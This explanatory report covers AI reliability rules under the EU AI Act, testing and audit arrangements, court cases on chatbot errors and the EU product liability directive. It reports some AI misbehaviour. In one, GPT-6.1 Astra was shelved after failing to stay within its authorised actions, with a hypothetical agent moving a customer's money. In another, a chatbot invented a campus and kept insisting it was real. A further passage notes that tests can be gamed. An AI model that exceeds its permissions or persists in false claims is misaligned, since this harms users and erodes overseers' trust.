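The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by their intended use, and its main duties on reliability apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. A bank in the EU that uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan will soon have to document how accurate the system is, but it will have to document much less if it uses the same model to answer questions about fees.

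### Which uses count as high-risk

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness checks, life and health insurance pricing, education and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. The high-risk rules also cover AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An assistant that only tells a savings customer whether she can close her account doesn't seem to belong to either group. The bank must tell her she is talking to an AI system, but the Act's high-risk rules don't require the bank to show how often the system is wrong.

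Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. The provider is the company that puts the finished system on the market, which may or may not be the developer of the model inside it. According to the law firm William Fry, the relevant descriptions under the European Commission's draft guidelines include the instructions, technical documents and advertising. If a system has a broad purpose that includes one high-risk use, the whole system counts as high-risk. A bank that added credit checks to its fee assistant could therefore bring all of the assistant's work under the high-risk rules, which gives it a reason to run the credit checks in a separate system.

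The rules treat systems that make decisions differently from systems that only inform. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a system as high-risk if it determines whether someone gets a public benefit. Further Commission guidance excludes a system that only identifies people who may need preventive care, provided its output doesn't affect who gets access. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that only explains a benefit is probably not high-risk. But if a chatbot wrongly answers that someone doesn't qualify, she may never apply, as in the Guardian's Allowance example. She then loses the same money as if an official system had refused her, and she has no refusal to appeal.

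### Accuracy, instructions and oversight

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but sets no number. A single figure would hardly suit both exam marking and credit checks, so the provider has to judge what is appropriate, then declare the level and how it was measured. The Commission's task is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

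The requirement that systems "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" is ambiguous. It could mean that a system must stay 90% accurate from year to year, or that it must give the same applicant the same result twice. The first reading fits the words "in those respects" better. Under that reading, an assistant with a 90% chance of success on every task would satisfy the rule, even though its results vary from run to run.

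Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors that arise when people use the systems. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must guard against feedback loops. For example, a credit system that learns from its own decisions has no data on whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The deployer needs to know about such weaknesses. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the accuracy the provider found in testing and the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. For instance, the provider of a credit system might have to disclose that it makes more mistakes about applicants who recently moved to the country. The article requires measures of accuracy but doesn't mention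 calibration, which developers often leave out of their own reports too. The instructions go to the bank using the system, so a loan applicant may never see them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

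Awareness may not be enough, because in the experiments on reliance, people who knew that AI makes mistakes still accepted many wrong answers. The article requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't specify how many errors they should catch. Suppose one system is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisors catch half of the errors, while another is wrong 6% of the time but looks so convincing that its supervisors catch only a tenth. The first lets through errors in 5% of cases and the second in 5.4%, even though the second would have the better accuracy figure in its instructions.

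For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before a deployer acts on it. This helps less if the same lookalikes fool both people. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

### A later start

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the listed uses, such as credit checks, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed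 and don't depend on when the standards appear.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are mostly cosmetic. The delay also means that people assessed by such systems before December 2027 won't have the protection of these articles.

Some people will wait longer for the high-risk rules to protect them, because the rules will cover a system already in use on the starting date only if someone later changes its design significantly. A credit system that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside them for years. This gives providers a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the system more reliable. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

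Lawmakers also softened a duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

### Duties on general-purpose models

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fall under a separate part of the Act because their developers don't build them for a single use. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able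 to fine developers since August 2026.

No article sets a minimum accuracy for these models. The information that developers must give other companies could still help with everyday reliability, since the provider of a credit system needs it to write honest instructions. But most developers of free, open models are exempt from this duty, so a company that builds on one may have to do all the testing itself.

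The Act requires more testing of the most powerful models. The European Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires their developers to carry out evaluations, including adversarial tests, to find and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm. Tests for large-scale harm from advanced capabilities are unlikely to reveal that an assistant quotes the wrong fee, even though that error would do considerable harm in total if it reached a million customers.

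### Audits and voluntary promises in the United States

American measures have concentrated on large developers and on who checks them. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but such audits suit severe risks better than everyday reliability. A bank's assistant may run on several versions of a model in a year, and its answers also depend on the bank's own documents and instructions, which an audit of the developer wouldn't cover. California's SB 813 and its auditor registry concern who is fit to assess AI systems. Approved auditors could help with severe risks or everyday reliability, depending on what they test, but the registry itself doesn't set a level of accuracy.

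The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the heads of leading technology companies had signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and covers extremely powerful AI rather than ordinary mistakes in customer service, so it gives a savings customer no assurance about the next answer she reads.

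### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Aircraft engineers don't promise that nothing will ever fail. They rank failures by the harm they could do and set a maximum rate for each rank. For catastrophic failures, the US aviation target is one per billion flight hours. Industrial safety has a similar scale of "safety integrity levels" for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, with SIL 4 the strictest. Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a chance of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. (For equipment that acts only in an emergency, the band in the standard in fact runs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.)

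Engineers cannot show by testing alone that a system meets the aviation target of a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. If the chance of a failure in any hour is r, the chance of no failures in n hours is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. To be 95% confident that a system meets the target, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight.

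They therefore also analyse the design and duplicate important parts. If two parts each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion. Duplicating a language model helps much less, because the copies tend to fail together.

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The operating conditions are known for an aircraft part but hard to describe for a general-purpose chatbot, because people ask it about anything. Suppose a model is wrong on 0.5% of questions about overdrafts and 10% of questions about pensions. If 90% of the questions it gets are about overdrafts and the rest are about pensions, its error rate is 1.45%. If the split is even, the same model's error rate is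 5.25%.

It is therefore easier to set a failure target for a particular deployment than for a model. A bank knows roughly what its customers ask and what each kind of mistake costs them. The table shows possible targets for a bank whose assistant answers 12 million questions a year. The numbers of tolerated errors are invented. The last column shows how many test answers the bank would need, with no errors of that kind, to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

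| Kind of error | Tolerated per year | Maximum rate | Test answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 120,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Wrong fee, costing $200 | 1,200 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong advice, costing $20,000 | 12 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

The bank could run the first test in a day and, with some automation, the second. It couldn't have people mark three million answers before launch. For the most expensive mistakes, it would do better to limit the damage, for example by keeping the assistant from answering questions that could lead to them or by letting customers reverse a decision.

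Companies need to define failure as carefully as they set a target for it. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, so the bank would also need a target for how many questions the assistant answers itself.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those components could then have to meet both aviation's numerical targets and the Act's "appropriate level", which the Act does not quantify.

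### Minimum thresholds for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues want companies to borrow the principle behind aviation certification. A company would set minimum scores for consistency and safety, which an agent would have to reach before it moved from a closed trial to real work. The company would then record and investigate incidents. On Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* website, the same group calls for companies to require "reliability certification before deployment". The researchers don't propose specific minimums, but they think the requirements should be stricter the more an agent does without human review. For example, if a clerk would have caught nine in ten of an assistant's errors, an assistant that works without her should be allowed only a tenth as many.

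Choosing what to put a threshold on is harder, because a threshold for consistency makes sense only alongside one for accuracy. In the airline benchmark described earlier, a minimum score of 0.75 for consistent results would have admitted Claude 3 Haiku, which consistently failed most tasks, and rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed more than three times as many tasks as Haiku.

Small tests also make pass marks unfair. On a test of 26 tasks, an agent that can do 80% of such work could easily score from 65% to 95%. If the pass mark were 80%, chance would decide the result for many agents whose ability is near that level. A company could use more tasks, but these cost money.

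Testing can be a substantial cost for a small company. Suppose a firm has 500 test questions, words each one in six ways and runs every version five times, producing 15,000 answers. If people take two minutes to mark each answer, the marking takes 500 hours and costs $10,000 at $20 an hour. A bank would recover this by preventing 50 errors that cost $200 each, but a local shop with a chatbot might never recover it. EU lawmakers have accepted part of this objection. The Digital Omnibus extends some of the Act's concessions for small businesses, such as simpler technical documents, to companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits.

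Models also change quickly, and each change can make earlier test results out of date. If the firm in the example gets a new version every month and repeats the whole test, it will spend $120,000 a year. It could save money by using software to mark questions that have one clear answer and by retesting only what a change affects. It could also keep the old version running until the new one passes. That works only if the developer continues to offer the old version, so a deployer might want its contract to guarantee this.

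Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn that a developer could game the tests by improving its scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that a company could treat a good score as sufficient reason to launch too early. Calibration is especially easy to game, since a model can achieve it by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. The Princeton website recommends tests that software can vary, for example by renaming the fields in a database or reordering the results, so that a model can't succeed by memorising them. Even then, a company that runs its own tests can choose easy tasks or publish only its best results, so the value of a threshold depends on who runs the test.

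### Who should do the measuring?

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of AI systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit checks and recruitment, assess their own compliance without an outside body. Developers and providers have some advantages as testers because they know the system best, can examine it before anyone else uses it, and can fix the problems they find. They also lose money if the system fails.

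OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a developer will sometimes accept that loss. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Pan and colleagues treat this kind of failure separately from a wrong answer, because an agent can complete its task and still exceed its permissions. A bank would want to know about such failures, since an agent that a customer has asked to check a balance shouldn't also move her money.

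The decision is evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they stop every release they should, because outsiders mostly see the models that pass. If OpenAI had set a looser limit and released the model, customers could not easily have known. A developer could make its decisions easier to judge by publishing the pass mark before running the test.

An outside auditor can check the developer's work, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep its client happy. Even if auditors are honest, a developer can hire several and show customers only the most favourable report. If three auditors each have an independent 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unreliable system, the developer has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one pass. A public register of audits would help if companies had to enter each audit before they knew the result.

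Full Fact, a charity that tested chatbots every day for ten weeks, argues that AI companies shouldn't assess their own models. It cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that auditors should have access to companies' systems, report to outsiders such as regulators, and not be embedded within the companies. Full Fact is independent but lacks that access, so it can test only publicly available products after their release. Its first report covered 22 questions, which was enough to expose outdated answers about asylum support, but a bank would learn little from it about how reliably a chatbot answers questions about overdrafts.

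Universities are in a similar position, and independent testing can be expensive. Rabanser and colleagues disclose that they received computing credits from OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies whose models they tested. Nothing suggests that the credits affected the results, but a public body that intends to test every new model will need a budget that doesn't depend on the companies it tests.

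A regulator can demand information that a charity or a university can't. But it is slow, as the EU's late standards and unfinished national authorities show. It may do best to leave routine testing to others, keep some test questions secret, and check a sample of the results itself.

A regulator could also require companies to report how much people use their systems. Pan and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a failure rate from incident reports without also knowing the amount of use. For example, we can't use Charlotin's database of more than 2,000 court cases to work out how often AI tools invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with them. If two banks each report that their assistant quoted 50 wrong fees, but one assistant answered 100,000 questions and the other 10 million, the first assistant was wrong 100 times as often.

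## Who bears the loss when someone relies on a wrong answer?

Suppose a bank's assistant wrongly tells a savings customer that she can close her account for free, and she loses $200 by doing so. The assistant took the answer from an outdated document that the bank had forgotten to replace. The developer could have prevented the loss by training the model to notice the document's date, the bank by testing the assistant, and the customer by calling to check, so someone has to decide which of them pays.

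Her simplest claim is against the bank, which gave her the answer and has a contract with her. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. Courts will usually apply ordinary contract, negligence, misrepresentation and consumer protection law to the businesses involved. A claim against the developer is harder because she normally has no contract with it, and courts are often reluctant to make a company compensate a stranger for a purely financial loss. The bank could try to recover the $200 from the developer, but their contract may limit what the developer owes.

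### The airline chatbot case

The best-known ruling on such a claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website that day to book a flight to Toronto. The airline offers lower fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its policy doesn't allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

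Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website.

To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers found the airline careless because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to make the chatbot accurate. The airline didn't explain why customers should trust one page of its website more than the chatbot, or check one part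 of the site against another, so Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two sums in the decision are each wrong by C$10. His own figures imply damages of C$670.88.)

Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that this is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also gave Rivers no information about how its chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so he didn't have to decide how accurate a chatbot must be, or whether a clearly worded term could have protected the airline. A bank that could show it had tested its assistant on thousands of questions might persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care, and the customer would then bear the $200 herself.

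The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English courts will reason much as Rivers did, but lists the required level of oversight and the effect of disclaimers among the open questions.

### Does a warning shift the loss to the user?

A Chinese court rejected a claim about a general-purpose chatbot, partly because the developer had warned its users. Sixth Tone reports that a user named Liang asked the chatbot about a university in June 2025. The chatbot invented a campus and kept saying it existed. When Liang produced proof, the chatbot offered compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

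The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person, so its promise to pay didn't bind the developer. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court asked whether the developer was at fault. Song and Wang, two lawyers who analysed the case, explain that the developer had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and by reminding users that answers might be wrong.

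The two rulings can be reconciled. An airline knows its own fares and can check its chatbot's answers against them, while the developer of a general chatbot can't check every possible answer about every university. But "common in the industry" is a weak standard, because under it no developer is at fault if they all use the same inadequate measures.

A regional court in Munich gave less weight to users' ability to check. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected its argument that users were responsible for checking them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the summaries are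 worded differently from their sources, they contain claims that no source makes, and the victims would otherwise have no remedy. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, the court also remarked that Google was in effect calling its own feature largely untrustworthy.

The ruling is a temporary injunction from May 2026 and was not yet final in June. It also protects people who never relied on the summaries. The publishers could not check what other people were reading about them, whereas the savings customer could have called her bank.

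The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Google liable for hallucinations*, argues that companies can't advertise superintelligent machines and then blame users for believing them. A company could reply that a product can be both impressive and fallible, but a customer has to decide how much to rely on an answer from everything the company shows her, including but not limited to the small print. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* contrasts a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page with one that addresses a customer by name inside her own account. The second invites much more reliance, so a general warning will probably protect the company less there.

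A warning that appears under every answer also doesn't help the customer decide which ones to check. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, checking every answer is more trouble for her than the mistakes are, so she is better off ignoring the warning. A warning that appeared only on doubtful answers would be more useful to her, and it would give the bank a better argument that she should have checked.

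### Lawyers and consultants

Courts hold lawyers responsible for the invented citations they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. He faulted the lawyers for not checking its output and for standing by the cases after others questioned them, but he saw nothing improper in using an AI tool.

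The High Court in London considered two such cases together in 2025, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, and warned that lawyers who file false material risk contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation. In one of the cases, the client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor filed it without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 cited authorities didn't exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator, so a professional can't escape responsibility by blaming someone else's use of AI.

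It makes sense to hold lawyers responsible, because they can look up a case in a minute and clients pay them for their judgment. Doing so hasn't stopped the problem, as the more than 2,300 cases in Charlotin's database show. Fining a lawyer also doesn't compensate a client whose case suffers.

Consultants answer mainly to the client who pays them. In 2025, Deloitte Australia repaid the final instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee after a university researcher found invented references in a report it had written for an Australian government department. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o model for part of the work. The department maintained that the recommendations still held. If the department had made a costly decision because of an invented reference, the partial refund would have covered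 little of the loss.

### Injury and damage under the EU's new rules

A wrong answer can also injure someone. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes companies liable for injuries from defective software even if they weren't careless. It covers software used on a device or over the internet, and it treats AI developers as manufacturers.

Suppose a man asks a medication app whether he can take two medicines together. The app wrongly answers yes, and he ends up in hospital. To get compensation, he has to show that the app was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can rightly expect. The court considers how the company presents the app and how people can be expected to use it, including when they aren't concentrating. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, so "always check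 with a doctor" would not be enough to protect the company. The app isn't defective just because a rival is more accurate. The directive gives no maximum error rate, so judges will have to decide how often such an app may be wrong.

The man must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. He may find this very hard, because the evidence is in the company's records. If he makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

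- The company doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The app obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the app is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

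The delay to the AI Act weakens the presumption about safety rules, because a claimant can't point to a breach of the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems until they apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

Companies may also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. In the *Krone* case, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for hours instead of minutes, and a reader's skin reacted badly. Mantrov's *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* explains that the EU's Court of Justice did not consider the newspaper a defective product. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the counterargument that *Krone* was a much simpler case about a newspaper, while an AI model could be a component that a product needs in order to work. This seems reasonable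 for the medication app, since the software itself produced the advice, but courts don't have to accept it, and a general chatbot looks more like the newspaper.

The directive covers only some kinds of loss, as these examples show.

| Loss after an AI system's error | Covered if the system is defective? |
|---|---|
| Hospital costs and lost wages | Yes |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
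| A firm's customer database that an agent deletes | No |
| $200 of interest on a savings account | No |
| A benefit that someone never applied for | No |

The savings customer would therefore get nothing under the directive. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a language model's bad career advice as another example the directive doesn't cover. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive won't change that because the losses are financial.

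For losses it does cover, the directive lets the injured man choose whom to pursue. A company that sells the app under its own name counts as its manufacturer. If the fault lies in the model, the model's developer can be liable too, and he can claim the full amount from either. No contract can take that right away. If the company used a free model released outside any business activity, only the company is liable.

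The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial update may bring an older product under the new rules. Developers replace their models so often that few AI products are likely to stay under the old rules for long.

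*Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, November 2026) reports that only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, which brings the total to at least three. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

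The German act goes further than the government's draft. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers. A man who sues only the maker of the medication app could therefore obtain evidence from the model's developer.

### Insurance

A company can pass some of its liability to an insurer if one is willing to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using forms from the data company Verisk. The exclusions are optional, so a business has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) advised insurance brokers to check business customers' policies for gaps before the new product liability act took effect.

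Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes policies that the startup Armilla has offered through Lloyd's of London since May 2025. They cover claims against a business when an underperforming AI product harms a customer or someone else. If "underperforming" means worse than when the insurer assessed the product, an assistant that has always been wrong 5% of the time isn't underperforming, and the bank might have to pay for those errors itself.

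Insurance could make products more reliable if insurers tested them and charged less to cover the better ones. Insurers would need records of past errors to set such prices, but few companies publish how often their systems fail.

### Who should pay?

Suppose a bank's assistant answers 100,000 questions a year about closing accounts and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs a customer $200. Customers would lose $200,000 a year. Suppose also that the bank could prevent nine in ten of the mistakes by spending $20,000 a year on testing and keeping its documents up to date, while checking every answer would cost customers $500,000. The bank would then be what the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the loss for the least money.

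| Rule | Bank's cost if it does nothing | Bank's cost if it acts | Customers' losses if the bank takes the cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bear every loss | $0 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| The bank pays if it was careless | $200,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The bank pays for every mistake | $200,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

If customers bear every loss, the bank's only reason to prevent mistakes is its reputation. If the bank has to pay, whether for every mistake or only for those caused by its carelessness, it saves money by preventing most of them. A bank that pays only for carelessness can stop once it has done what a court would consider reasonable, while one that pays for every mistake will keep looking for ways to prevent the last 100.

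The table's figures hold only if everyone who loses money makes a claim. Moffatt's case took 15 months from the first flight to the award, and few people would go through that for $200. If only 5% of the bank's customers claimed, doing nothing would cost it $10,000, less than the cost of preventing the mistakes. For small losses, then, a regulator or a collective lawsuit may affect the bank's behaviour more than any rule about individual claims.

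Liability also affects when an assistant should decline to answer. If the bank pays for each wrong answer, it has a reason to use the same 97.5% threshold the customer would choose and to pass questions that fall below it to staff. Without liability, the bank has little reason to pay for staff or to stop the assistant from guessing.

Too much liability could make companies decline useful questions. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives pension advice worth an average of $30 to a customer before errors, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and costs the customer $20,000. The average loss from errors is $20 per answer, so the advice is still worth having. If the bank had to cover those losses and earned only $1 per answer, it would stop giving the advice or charge for it. Some customers would then ask a general chatbot, which might be less accurate and whose developer might owe them nothing.

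The developer is sometimes the cheapest cost avoider. If 50 banks each spend $20,000 to work around the same fault in a model, they spend $1 million in total, while the developer might fix it once for $100,000. Large banks can demand a fix in their contracts, so it may be enough to let customers claim against the bank and let the bank and developer divide the loss between themselves. A small firm has to accept the developer's standard terms, which may leave it with losses it could not have prevented.

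Making developers pay for every loss would give them a strong reason to fix such faults. But a developer often can't tell whether a customer will use an answer to plan a visit to the bank or to cash in a pension, so it might raise prices for everyone or ban financial uses. Companies that give models away would have no sales revenue to cover the losses.

Another argument is that whoever profits from AI should pay for its mistakes. This would spread the losses. The $20,000 of mistakes that remain after the bank has acted would add 20 cents to the cost of each answer, which is easier to bear than a sudden loss of $200. However, the bank would probably pass this cost on to its customers, so those who check their answers would pay for those who don't.

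The best argument for leaving some losses with users is that only they know what they intend to do with an answer. A customer about to move $20,000 can spend $5 on a call to check the answer, but she would have no financial reason to call if the bank always compensated her in full. The EU directive allows courts to reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault. That seems fair when she ignored a specific warning, but less fair when the answer gave her no reason to doubt it.

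European lawmakers are still arguing about how much companies should pay. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over careless uses of AI. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022) called the EU's approach half-hearted and said that finding the best liability rules for AI remained an unsolved problem. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) recounts how the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 during a push for less regulation. The withdrawal left such claims to national law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the resulting gaps and the case for a new proposal.

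By October 2026, the centrist parties in the European Parliament disagreed about whether to bring back the AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green MEP: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". At a hearing on Germany's product liability bill, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that the bill could make products more expensive. The national consumer federation wanted stronger rights to evidence and, if victims turned out to need it, a compensation fund not paid for by the state (Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026).

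New rules on careless uses of AI would matter less to the savings customer, who already has a contract with her bank, than to people without one. For example, if a bank's AI system wrongly rejects a loan applicant, he may have no contract with the bank, no physical injury and no way to find out what went wrong.
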